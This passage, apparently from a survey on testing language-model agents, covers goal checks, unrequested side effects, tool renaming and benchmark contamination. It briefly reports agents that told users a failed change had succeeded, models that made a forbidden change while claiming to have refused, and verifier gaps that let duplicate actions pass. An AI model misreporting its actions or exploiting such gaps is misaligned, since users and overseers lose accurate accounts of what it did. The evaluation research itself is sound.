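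Language-model agents also receive their tasks in words, which removes some of the ambiguity in the coin experiment, where nobody told the CoinRun policy to fetch a coin. Bob asked for the cheapest flight, so an agent that still books AA-500 after the price swap has failed at a stated task. Probes that change the deciding fact in a task rely on the agent having been told what to do.

Exact symmetries are also rarer than they look because language-model agents depend on wording. If the tester renames flight AA-500 to QX-713 everywhere, each tool call has a renamed counterpart with the same effect and the same goal-check result, so both of Ravindran and Barto's conditions hold. They also hold if the tester renames the booking tool to "tool_7" and removes its description. A game-playing policy learns what an action does by trying it many times, but a language-model agent relies on the tool's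 name and description. It may therefore fail after this edit because it has lost information it needed, even though the task has not changed.

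## When two final states count as the same outcome

To check any relation between a source run and a follow-up run, the tester must decide which differences between final states matter. A correct agent appears to violate the relation if the tester counts a harmless difference, and a faulty agent passes if the tester overlooks a harmful one. Benchmark designers make this decision in four main ways. They match the whole final state against an expected one, compare it with a reference state field by field, test it against conditions that any valid state must meet, or ask a language model to judge the run.

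### Two correct bookings

Suppose the reservations table in Bob's travel task already has one entry, for a passenger, Alice. In run A, the agent books AA-500 at once. In run B, it first holds a seat on BA-200, notices the cheaper flight, releases the seat and then books AA-500. The system numbers holds and bookings in one sequence, so the hold uses R-102. A program then exports both tables.

| Run | ID | Passenger | Flight | Status | Created |
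|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first row | R-101 | Alice | BA-200 | Confirmed | 08:15:00 |
| A, second row | R-102 | Bob | AA-500 | Confirmed | 09:00:07 |
| B, first row | R-103 | Bob | AA-500 | Confirmed | 09:00:41 |
| B, second row | R-101 | Alice | BA-200 | Confirmed | 08:15:00 |

The row order differs because a database need not return rows in the order it stored them. Suppose the goal check uses a hash, a short string computed from data of any length. Changing one character of the data almost certainly changes the hash. If the check's author recorded the hash of run A's table as the expected result, run B fails, although Bob has the same flight.

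To repair the check, the tester normalizes both tables before hashing them. In this example, the tester deletes the creation time, replaces each automatic ID with a neutral label and sorts the rows by flight number. Both tables then contain the same two rows in the same order, (AA-500, Bob, confirmed) and (BA-200, Alice, confirmed), and produce the same hash. If N(S) is the normalized form of a state S, two final states S and S′ are equivalent when N(S) = N(S′). All the states that share a normalized form make up one equivalence class.

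The set C(x) of correct final states may contain several classes, as it does when both flights cost 300. A tester who compares two runs directly would then report a false violation if the agent booked a different flight in each.

Normalization can also remove too much. If a payment record refers to Bob's reservation as R-103, deleting the ID also deletes the evidence of what he paid for, so the tester has to replace it with the same neutral label in both tables. Normalization also has to preserve times and sequences that matter to the user, such as a flight's departure time or the order of songs in a queue.

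*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies part of this procedure to AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. Two runs can end with the same rows even when their logged changes differ in the order of database commands, redundant updates or storage format, so the study sorts the rows of each table before hashing them. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) found that only the clock timestamps varied when a simulated office system replayed a task from a fresh database. The automatic IDs were identical, but agents that take different routes, as in runs A and B, can still end up with different IDs.

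### The case for an expected state

An exact comparison gives the same verdict every time and catches deviations that nobody listed in advance. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade voice agents that handle airline, human-resources and IT-support calls. Each of the 213 scenarios comes with an expected final database. After the call, a program writes the expected and actual databases in a standard format and compares their hashes. The agent fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra, and the program then lists the differences.

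This works because the designers removed most choices from the tasks. A decision tree fixes what the simulated caller wants at each point, so the call should have a single correct result. They made an exception for authentication because callers can prove their identity in several valid ways. The program checks the login record separately and requires only that it contain every expected entry, so an unnecessary extra login step would also pass.

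Bogavelli and colleagues attribute every mismatch to the agent. That is justified only if the expected state is the only correct one and the simulated caller followed its script. In tests of four systems, they reran 12% of the trials because automatic checks flagged the caller, almost always for straying from its assigned behavior.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduce Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and office IT. Every task has a reference final state. The program checks whether a run's final state matches it and, if not, reports the fields that differ. By default, such a comparison is as strict as comparing hashes, but it also shows the tester whether a row has the wrong flight or only a later timestamp. The tester can also exempt individual fields or allow a tolerance for rounded amounts.

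The reference state must be unique here too, so Li, Ko and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes. That rules out ordinary requests such as finding any free half-hour with Dana. They also analyzed 79,853 failed runs and found a wrong value in 77.6% of them and an extra, unintended change in 43.3%. They treated the reference state as correct, so these figures can't show how many of the differences were harmless.

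When a task leaves the agent more freedom, a single reference state can be far too narrow. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Claude and the weaker GLM-5.2, work on 30 file-management tasks. Eighteen of GLM-5.2's final states passed both the benchmark's own verifier and a separate, automatically written check. Ten of these differed from Claude's accepted state for the same task, so a tester who used Claude's files as the reference would have rejected them even though they were correct.

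### Predicates and unrequested changes

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a final state. For Bob's request, it could require a confirmed reservation in his name on the cheapest flight with a free seat. This predicate accepts runs A and B without normalization, and it accepts either flight when the prices are equal. Its author needs to specify only what the request implies.

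In run C, the agent books AA-500, but the confirmation message gets lost. The agent calls the tool again, and Bob ends up with two reservations on the same flight. The predicate is still true, so the check passes a run that may charge him twice.

The missing requirement is that nothing else changed. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) uses two terms from program specification. The postcondition covers the change the user requested, and the frame condition restricts all other changes, including extra copies of a requested record.

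To test both, the tester first computes what changed. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software such as Slack, does this by comparing each table before and after the run. It lists the inserted rows, the deleted rows and the updated rows, which have the same ID as before but different contents. Let D be this list after normalization, R the changes that the task requires and A the changes that it permits. The final state is correct if

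R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ A.

The first half is the postcondition, and the second half is the frame condition. For Bob, R contains one new reservation on AA-500, and A might contain a log entry and a reduction of one in the flight's free seats. In run C, D contains two new reservations, so the frame condition fails. The comparison has to count copies, because the two reservations look identical once normalization has removed the IDs and timestamps, and a program that ignores repeats would merge them.

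AppWorld, released in 2024, has tests meant to accept alternative solutions while detecting collateral changes, but they can miss a duplicated action. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid for a work dinner, and the correct run sends three. When Abrich repeated the last request, the tests still passed. They check that no earlier request has changed and match each new request to an expected share by recipient, so they count the duplicate and the original as one.

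Abrich repeated the final action of a correct run in 48 AppWorld tasks, built from 16 templates. In 11 templates, the repeat changed nothing further. In the other five, it made a further change, which the tests caught in three templates and missed in two: the payment template and one that let the agent add a song to a queue twice. With a count added to each faulty test, the new tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

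The same audit covered WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. When Abrich filled in a form field that the task didn't mention and ran the check once after submission, all 36 edited runs passed. A script on the page was supposed to flag such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the flag. In both benchmarks, the checks rejected every deliberately incomplete or wrong result.

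Abrich designed the edits after reading the checks' code, so these counts don't show how often agents benefit from the gaps. But agents did send the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs from AppWorld's own baseline experiments.

With a frame condition, the opposite risk is that a tester blames the agent for changes it didn't make. In one VeriEvolve comparison, the only remaining difference was a duplicate folder that file-synchronization software had created after the run. A tester can identify some of these changes by leaving the environment idle for the length of a run and recording what changes.

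### Judging the reply and the evidence

Some requirements, such as telling the user about a fee, leave no trace in a database. In 30 of its 507 tasks, Thinkingbox also uses a language model to check the agent's final reply against written criteria, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification. In the other 477 tasks, an agent that makes the right change and then misdescribes it still passes.

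*EVA-Bench* applies model judges to every call. One checks for invented facts and broken policies, and another checks the audio for errors in spoken details such as confirmation codes. For the judges that Bogavelli and colleagues compared with human linguists, agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linguists had seen the models' analyses before rating the text-based criteria, which may have raised the agreement.

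An agent's reply is a poor substitute for the final state. In one Thinkingbox run, an employee asked for permission to write to an internal system. The tool returned an error because he already had read-only access, but the agent told him it had updated his access. A judge who saw only that message would have no reason to doubt it. Khurdi also found the reverse in models from one family, which made a forbidden change while saying they had refused.

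For *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 40 personal-assistant tasks involving calendars, email, notes and files, and counted any of a set of acceptable final states as success. They then made a second version of each task in which the agent described its changes in text instead of making them. In the second version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.78 to 66.71 out of 100, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 59.74 to 64.57.

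The text version is also an easier task, because an agent that only describes a calendar entry can't save it to the wrong calendar. The gap therefore reflects both an easier task and weaker checking. Liang and colleagues trace seven of the 80 differences to failures in carrying out the task. In those seven, the text version scored 76.57 points higher on average, which is more than enough to produce the overall gap.

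Reading the state doesn't help if the program reads too little of it. The snapshots that Liang and colleagues describe record the names of reminders and the titles of notes. Comparing these snapshots alone would miss a reminder with the right name but the wrong date.

An agent can also reach the right result in a way the task forbids. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but relies on evidence the agent should not have used, or on a search it didn't carry out properly. One question asks whether an employee, Morgan, could have known by 5 March that a customer might leave. An agent that says yes because of a report from 12 March has used evidence from after the cutoff, even if yes is the right answer.

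Flynt's program records which documents the agent opened and scores the answer and the path separately. It then multiplies the weighted total by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of access violations. A run with a violation rate of 50% keeps a quarter of its score.

In the best-documented example, an agent reported that a page did not exist, when in fact it did and the agent had never opened it. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the reply 0.90 and 0.85, while Flynt's program gave it 0. The judges had received only the question and the reply, so they could not check the claim. The result is evidence against judging from text alone, and a judge with access to the documents might have done better. The agent's answer was wrong in this example and in Flynt's other two detailed examples, so none of the three shows a right answer reached from forbidden evidence.

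An agent booking Bob's flight could read another customer's private file along the way. If such actions matter to the test, the tester can include the access log in the final state. Two runs that produce the same reservation then count as different outcomes if only one of them opened the file.

### Errors in existing goal checks

τ-bench, which dates from 2024, grades customer-service agents by the final state of a database. Its successor, τ²-bench, also checks actions and replies. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review complete runs from τ²-bench and three other benchmarks of tool use, and compared the experts' verdicts with the official ones.

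| Benchmark | Main method of checking | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database hash and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the tool calls and final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The table shows that each method can go wrong often enough to matter. If an edit makes errors in the check more common, those errors could lower an agent's measured success rate by ten points. The table doesn't rank the methods, because the benchmarks have different tasks and the τ²-bench runs came from a different agent.

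Eight of the 11 errors in τ²-bench made it fail correct work, and the other three made it pass incorrect work. In one of the eight, the user canceled two reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required the text "1628", a total that included the canceled flights. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this error under retail, although it concerns flights.) In one of the three, the user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

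With model judges, the verdict can also change between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and obtained scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The benchmark's judge writes new criteria for each task in every run. The agent also started afresh each time, so the judge doesn't account for the whole spread. Still, a tester comparing one source run of the benchmark with one follow-up run could easily mistake this variation for the effect of an edit.

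Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend testing state predicates first and using a judge only for what predicates can't express. The judge can't overrule a failed predicate. Their own benchmark works this way, and its verdict agreed with the experts' in 401 of 420 cases and was too strict in the other 19. Its tasks differ from those in the audit, so this result supports the design but doesn't prove that it would fix the other benchmarks. Vaghasiya and colleagues also name OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of desktop-computer tasks, among those that similar errors could affect, but they did not audit it.

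Mistakes in the instructions or the reference data can have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports defects in 28 tasks, about a third of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In 57% of those tasks, the check didn't match the instructions. One check required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, a requirement missing from the instructions. The maintainers kept this frame condition and added it to the instructions. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for building data pipelines, found correct outputs that failed because the reference data contained duplicate rows.

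VeriEvolve tests whether language models can write the checks. For each of its 30 file tasks, a model wrote a check and a set of correct and incorrect final states to try it on. The checks agreed with the benchmark's own verifier on all 141 of these states. On 122 other states, which agents produced while attempting the tasks, the checks agreed with the verifier on 113, wrongly passed three and wrongly failed six. The perfect first score is weak evidence because the same model family wrote both the checks and the states. The second sample isn't random, because Li, Yuksel and colleagues kept only the state that each check ranked highest in each round.

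The three wrong passes came from incomplete checks. One looked for placeholder files in only five of the eight empty folders that needed them. Another overlooked small differences in the text and a missing line break at the end of a file. The third didn't require a specific piece of code. To repair a check, VeriEvolve compared the wrongly accepted state with a correct one and built pairs of test states that differed only in the feature the check had missed. The revised check had to accept one state in each pair, reject the other, and give the right verdict on every earlier state. This fixed all three checks, although VeriEvolve needed the benchmark's verifier to find out which passes were wrong.

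A tester can try out a check in a similar way before running any agent. In Bob's task, the check should accept runs A and B and reject run C.

### Transforming the class with the environment

If the tester renames budget.csv to plan.csv, a goal check that opens budget.csv has to change, just as a check that hardcodes a flight number has to change when the flight number does. If the check compares a hash of the final state with an expected hash, the tester can't work out the new expected hash from the old one, so they have to keep the full reference state, apply the renaming to it and hash the result.

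The order of these steps matters. If S_f is a correct final state of the source run, the follow-up state S′_f matches it when

N(S′_f) = N(ψ(S_f)).

The tester applies ψ, the map that gives the expected change, and then normalizes. In the worked example, normalization sorts the reservations by flight number, so AA-500 comes before BA-200. After the tester renames AA-500 to QX-713, Bob's row belongs after Alice's. A program that normalized before renaming would leave the rows in the wrong order and report a violation.

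The normalization rules may need editing as well. If they delete a column called "created_at" and the tester renames that column to "ts", the timestamps stay in and every follow-up run appears to differ from its source run.

An edit can also change how many classes are correct. When both flights cost 300, raising the price of BA-200 leaves Bob one valid booking instead of two, and removing every seat leaves none. Lowering the price of BA-200 from 500 to 300 in the original task turns one valid booking into two, and a check with a single reference state would reject one of them. Someone who edits a Thinkingbox or *EVA-Bench* database therefore has to confirm again that only one final state is correct. A check that computes the valid flights from the edited table avoids this problem.

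The frame condition must also use the edited starting state. If the tester adds a third flight and then compares the final state with the original S₀, the new flight appears in D as an unrequested change, and the check attributes the tester's edit to the agent.

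## The case for renaming tools, files and identifiers

An agent calls a tool by writing its name, opens a file by writing its path, and edits a program using the names in it. Researchers who favor renaming argue that new names don't make a task harder as long as the descriptions of what they refer to stay, because an agent that understands the task can look up what each name means. On this view, an agent whose success rate falls after a renaming was relying on names it remembered.

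The worry is greatest for agents trained by trajectory fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate a strong model's recorded runs on many tasks. They often then test the trained model in the same environments, with the same tool names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, distinguish learning what each tool does (semantic learning) from learning to produce certain names and formats because they appeared in the recordings (an interface shortcut). Both produce the same score under the original names, so a tester has to change the names to tell them apart.

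### Applying one map everywhere

A renaming is a map r from old names to new names. It must be one-to-one, because if the tester renamed flights AA-500 and BA-200 both to QX-713, neither the agent nor the goal check could tell them apart. The tester applies r to every name in the environment state, the tool list, the request, the tools' replies and error messages, and the goal check.

If the tester misses a single reference when renaming a tool, a good agent can fail. For example, the tester might rename Bob's seat-holding tool from "hold_seat" to "keep_seat", while the search tool's reply still names "hold_seat" as the next tool to call. An agent that follows the reply gets an error.

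The effect can be large when the goal check requires a name that the agent never sees. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. The models wrote each specification in one go, without acting as agents. A program then checked the specification against a list of properties, which it looked up by name. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the list included at least one name that the task description never mentioned. Models could sometimes guess these names, because TLA+ specifications follow naming conventions such as "TypeOK". After the renaming, the checker looked for "Octvcq" instead of the conventional name.

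Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 11.3% to zero on those 78 tasks, and from 28.3% to 18.2% on all 111. Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same specifications by their behavior, ignoring names, on the 90 tasks where they could do so. Under that grading the rate fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%, which could be chance, so most of the original drop came from the goal check.

Replacing too much also causes trouble, because programmers use ordinary words as names, and a program that replaces every match in a task description will alter unrelated sentences. Bisharat and colleagues had to protect 45 descriptions from this. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, a master's thesis on Java programs, Drăgoi (2026) leaves alone names that can't change, such as "toString" and "equals", which code outside the project relies on, and the names of classes that outside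 frameworks manage. Drăgoi's tool also saves the map of old names to new ones that it used on the program and applies it to the tests.

### Renaming actions with PIPE

Gu and colleagues built PIPE, a small program that sits between the agent and its environment. It replaces the action names in the prompt and in every later observation. When the agent calls an action by its new name, PIPE translates the call back and passes it to the environment. If the agent uses an old name, PIPE rejects the call and returns a message giving the new one. The environment and the goal check never change, which avoids many of the missed references that come from editing files one by one.

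There are two kinds of renaming. One replaces each name with a synonym, such as "find" for "search", which several reviewers had checked for equivalence. The other uses the meaningless names z1, z2 and so on, and keeps the descriptions of what the actions do. Gu and colleagues tested agents in 16 environments from two benchmarks, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, with tasks that include household chores, database queries and science experiments. Their measure is the score gap,

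Δ = score with original names − score with new names,

and they read a large gap as a sign of dependence on the original names.

The largest gaps came from WebShop, a simulated online store in which the agent can only search and click. The table gives scores on AgentBench's version. The AgentLM and Agent-FLAN models, unlike the GPT models, had trained on recorded runs from AgentBench.

| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
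|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

AgentLM-14B had the best score under the original names and lost nearly all of it when "search" became "query" and "click" became "select". The three GPT models' scores changed much less over AgentBench as a whole. Averaged over both renamings and all six environments, GPT-3.5 gained 4.9 points, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.2 and GPT-5-mini lost 4.8, while AgentLM-14B lost 16.0. Much of AgentLM-14B's loss comes from WebShop. Without WebShop, its average loss is 7.6 points and AgentLM-7B's is 2.0.

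These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training from the choice of model. AgentLM derives from Llama 2, a model family from 2023, and the table doesn't include Llama 2 before that training. The AgentGym experiments are better controlled, because Gu and colleagues tested four Qwen and Gemma models before and after fine-tuning them on recorded runs. Renaming lowered these models' scores by an average of 1.9 points before fine-tuning and 8.1 points after it.

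The models nevertheless retained much of what they had learned. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score on AgentGym's version of WebShop from 9.6 to 88.9, and the trained model still scored 84.0 with synonyms and 81.8 with meaningless names. Trajectory fine-tuning therefore does not always cause the collapse shown in the table, even in WebShop.

The agents' calls are more direct evidence than their scores that they remember old names. In one run, an agent kept trying to "click" on a shirt size after PIPE had replaced that action with "press" in its instructions. In SciWorld, the science environment, the trained Gemma3-4B made about 13 calls per task under old names when the new names were synonyms, compared with 0.15 before training. Added difficulty alone would not make an agent keep using a name that its instructions had replaced.

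Models without this fine-tuning can also default to familiar labels. In AgentGym's database environment, PIPE changed the label that opens a block of database code from "sql" to "query". Gemma3-4B without the fine-tuning still used the old label about seven times per task. Programmers commonly use that label, so the model probably learned it in its general training.

Gu and colleagues suggest that models develop shortcuts when they have to learn many tools from few examples. This explanation fits SciWorld, which has 26 action names, and the database environment, where training produced no comparable gap. It doesn't fit WebShop, where the worst failures involved only two actions.

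### Interface Reliance

PIPE's strict version forbids the old names. To find out which name an agent prefers when it has a choice, Gu and colleagues offered every action under both its original name and a synonym, and either name worked. They then calculated Interface Reliance (IR):

IR = exp[(1/K) × the sum over all K tasks of ln((n_ori + α)/(n_syn + α))].

Here n_ori and n_syn count the agent's calls under the original name and the synonym in one task, and α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means the agent used the original name about three times as often as the synonym. Agents may favor whichever name comes first in the prompt, so the test runs once in each order.

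The logarithm stops a few long tasks from dominating the result. Suppose an agent calls a tool 20 times under its original name in one task, and once under the synonym in another. The ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but their IR is 3.2.

Trained models showed a strong preference in some environments. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, AgentLM-70B had an IR of 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In SciWorld, the IRs of the four Qwen and Gemma models ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 before fine-tuning and from 2.7 to 7.7 afterward.

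On WebShop, however, AgentLM-70B had an IR of 0.93 even though renaming had cut its score from 50.2 to almost nothing. Perhaps it could use either name while both were available but failed once the familiar one was gone. Another explanation is possible, because an agent that makes no valid calls under either name gets a ratio of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. An IR near 1 is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle new names.

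The two measures can also help developers decide when to stop training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of recorded runs. On database tasks, early training raised the score under the original names but lowered it under new ones, and the IR rose. With more training, the scores under new names recovered. On SciWorld, the gap between scores under original and new names persisted through all eight passes. A developer who watched only the original score could have picked a version more fragile than a later one.

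### Renaming a code repository

Coding agents face a related problem because their benchmarks use public software that models may have read in training. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from well-known Python projects, and an agent must repair the code so that hidden tests pass. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first showed four models only a task's ID and fragments of the bug report. For more than 65% of tasks, each model produced details that were not in its prompt, such as the names of affected files. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests.

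They then changed the tasks at four levels:

- Level 1 rewords the bug report.
- Level 2 renames the project's files, modules, classes, functions and variables.
- Level 3 reorders the definitions within a file.
- Level 4 rewrites code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

Level 2 does not change the repository. A translator breaks each name into parts and replaces each part consistently, so "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite" and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names. It does not rename Python's own names or those of outside libraries. When the agent tries to open a renamed file, the translator substitutes the real path, runs the command, and applies the renaming to the output before the agent sees it. It keeps a list of the substitutions made during the run and reverses only those. The hidden tests run on the repaired code under its original names.

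For levels 3 and 4, which do alter files, the tests that passed before the edit still had to pass, and the tests that exposed the bug still had to fail. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at each level, averaged over three randomly generated versions of each task.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Level 1: reworded report | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
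| Level 2: new names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Level 3: new order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Level 4: rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Renaming lowered all three models' scores more than any other single level, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward renaming, because the researchers applied it to the whole project but, to save computing time, limited levels 3 and 4 to files or code involved in the repair. With all four levels applied, the score of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, but on 300 tasks selected for the strongest signs of leakage.

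Renaming alone also raised the average number of actions by 33% for GPT-5.4-mini and by 112% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent working with the original names went straight to the faulty file and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it took 217 actions and submitted the same repair.

A longer search could mean that the agent could no longer use its memory of the project or that the new names were harder to use. As a control, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied all four levels to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, though it needed 8% more actions with them. They conclude that the changes do not make tasks intrinsically harder to solve, but the sample is small for that conclusion. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A proportional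 loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

Drăgoi found that renaming identifiers did not significantly change the scores of Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Drăgoi gave plausible new names to an average of about 900 identifiers per task, and each agent attempted each version of a task ten times. Claude Code's average score rose by 2.6 points after renaming, and Codex's fell by 0.3. Drăgoi suggests that agents can recover from a misleading memory because they read the current code and run its tests.

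The score in that study is the share of tests passed, including many that had passed before the repair, so an agent could leave the bug in place and still score well. This makes the measure less sensitive than SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule. The renaming also covered only files near the repair, so an agent could still recognize the rest of the project.

### Fourteen ways to rewrite a program

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, treat renaming as one of 14 edits that leave a Python program's behavior unchanged. Nine of them rewrite existing code:

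- renaming local variables
- swapping the two branches of an if-else statement
- splitting a joint condition into nested ones
- swapping the sides of a comparison
- swapping the operands of an addition or similar operation
- adding a double negation
- rewriting a "for" loop with an explicit iterator
- unrolling one pass of a "while" loop
- splitting a string in two

The other five insert code that has no effect. Two wrap a block in a condition that is always true or in an error handler that passes every error on. Three add a block that never runs, an unused string, or a method with an unreachable body. The strings and methods contain words from the bug report, so an agent that searches for those words also finds decoys.

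Each edit needs safeguards. Changing a + b to b + a is safe for numbers but not for text, where it changes the order of the letters. Renaming a local variable can change what a program does if the program inspects its own variable names. The renaming edit therefore skips function names, parameters, loop variables and any variable assigned more than once. It picks the new name from a dictionary of synonyms or, if it finds none, uses five random letters.

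To validate the edits, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one separately at every eligible place in three projects, SymPy (a mathematics library), sqlfluff (a checker for database code) and xarray (a library for labeled arrays). All of the projects' tests, about 43,000 in total, gave the same result before and after each edit. Mahmud and colleagues also ran each task's own tests on every edited version before giving it to an agent.

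The main experiment used 54 tasks, four models and two agent programs. For each edited version, a generator picked three of the 14 edits at random and applied them to 70% of the eligible places in the selected files. Every agent attempted each original task 20 times and 20 edited versions once each, making 17,280 runs in total. The success rate fell on the edited versions in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, significantly in six.

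Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest fall, 6.7 points, on SWE-bench Pro with the simpler agent program. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of that fall. The same model and program lost only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with one agent program and 5.2 with the other, so a model's result in one setup may not carry over to another.

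Mahmud and colleagues describe an experiment that would apply one edit at a time, but they did not run it, so their results can't be broken down by edit. Each version combined three edits chosen from 14, and only about a fifth of the versions included variable renaming, so the study provides little evidence about renaming in particular.

One run shows a practical advantage of translating names instead of editing files. The agent looked through the project's history, saw that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version. With a translator, the repository contains no such change to undo.

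### The objection that names are information

Critics of renaming reply that agents use a tool's name to work out what it does, so a meaningless name makes the task harder for any agent. *Live API-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, supports this objection. It replaced each function's name with "func" and a number but kept the descriptions, and scores fell on all three of its datasets, slightly on one and severely on the other two. GPT-5-mini's result on WebShop fits the same explanation. The model lost only two points with synonyms but 35 with meaningless names, even though it had not had AgentBench's trajectory fine-tuning.

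Keeping the descriptions doesn't fully answer this objection. An agent has to connect "z2" with its description every time it chooses an action, which may be hard to keep doing over a long run. Bisharat and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model on some of their tasks and tested it on others. Random names lowered its success rate on the unseen tasks by 4.9 points, a drop that memory of those tasks can't explain.

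Gu and colleagues have two replies. A synonym keeps the information in a name, so a large drop with synonyms is harder to blame on missing information. And if the new names made a task harder for every model, untrained models should do worse too. Both replies apply to the AgentLM results on WebShop, where the performance of those models collapsed with synonyms and that of the three GPT models did not.

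The replies depend on good synonyms, and some of the synonyms are doubtful. PIPE replaces "close" with "seal" and "inventory" with "bag". *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyze satellite images, changes only the first word of each tool's name. This preserves most of the information, but it turns "zoom" into "widen". In the SWE-bench renaming, "LedgerSuite" is a plausible class name, but a programmer would not expect it to involve database queries, so the renaming may mislead an agent as well as remove a familiar name.

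Untrained models can also score lower when tools are renamed with synonyms. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 21.9 to 6.7 when "search" became "find" and "click" became "press", and the untrained Gemma3-4B's fell from 28.3 to 11.6. A tester who saw only a trained agent's score there could easily conclude that the agent had memorized the interface, when the new names were just harder to use. The evidence for memorization is strongest when a trained agent fails with synonyms, the same model handled them before training, and the failed run contains calls to the old names.

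## The case for rearranging the screen

Websites move buttons, change colors and reorder menus, and users zoom out or switch to a dark theme. People usually cope, because a "Confirm booking" button does the same thing wherever it appears. Researchers who favor rearranging the screen argue that agents should cope too. On this view, an agent that fails after a redesign was relying on a control's position or appearance rather than its function.

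### From an instruction to a click

An agent that operates a website can receive the page as a screenshot, as text or as both. The text may be the page's code or its accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers provide to screen readers. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) describes a common combination in which a program draws a numbered box around each button, link and image in the screenshot, then lists the page's elements as text in the order they appear in the page's code.

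Suppose Bob's agent has found the flight and only has to press "Confirm booking". With numbered boxes, it can answer "click 17", and the browser finds the button. An agent that works from pixels alone has to give coordinates, such as (1000, 600), and the browser clicks whatever is there. Researchers use the term "grounding" for the step from an instruction to a location on the screen. Position, size and color affect grounding because they are part of the picture. An agent that reads a list of the page's elements depends less on these features, but the order of the list can matter because a language model receives the elements in sequence.

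If an edit moves or restyles controls but keeps every label and function, the correct final states stay the same, so the whole task satisfies an invariance relation: C(φ(x)) = C(x). The relation for a single click is equivariant, because the correct coordinates move with the control. If a page shrinks to 70% towards its top-left corner, the center of Bob's button moves from (1000, 600) to (700, 420). An agent that still clicks (1000, 600) hits whatever was near (1429, 857) before the page shrank.

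*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) provides six mock websites that come close to this ideal. A tester can replace one control, such as a pop-up calendar, without changing the request or the goal check. Every version of the control writes the same event to a log, and the goal check reads only the log. Of the 87 edited tasks, 82 change exactly one control. The published results combine original and edited tasks, so they don't show which controls cause trouble.

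Even these edits can change more than appearance. The agent picks a departure date on the rail site's calendar with one click. When a plain date field replaces the calendar, the agent has to type "4 October 2026" in the numeric format the field expects. A failure could then come from the date format rather than the new layout.

### Single clicks in GUI-Perturbed

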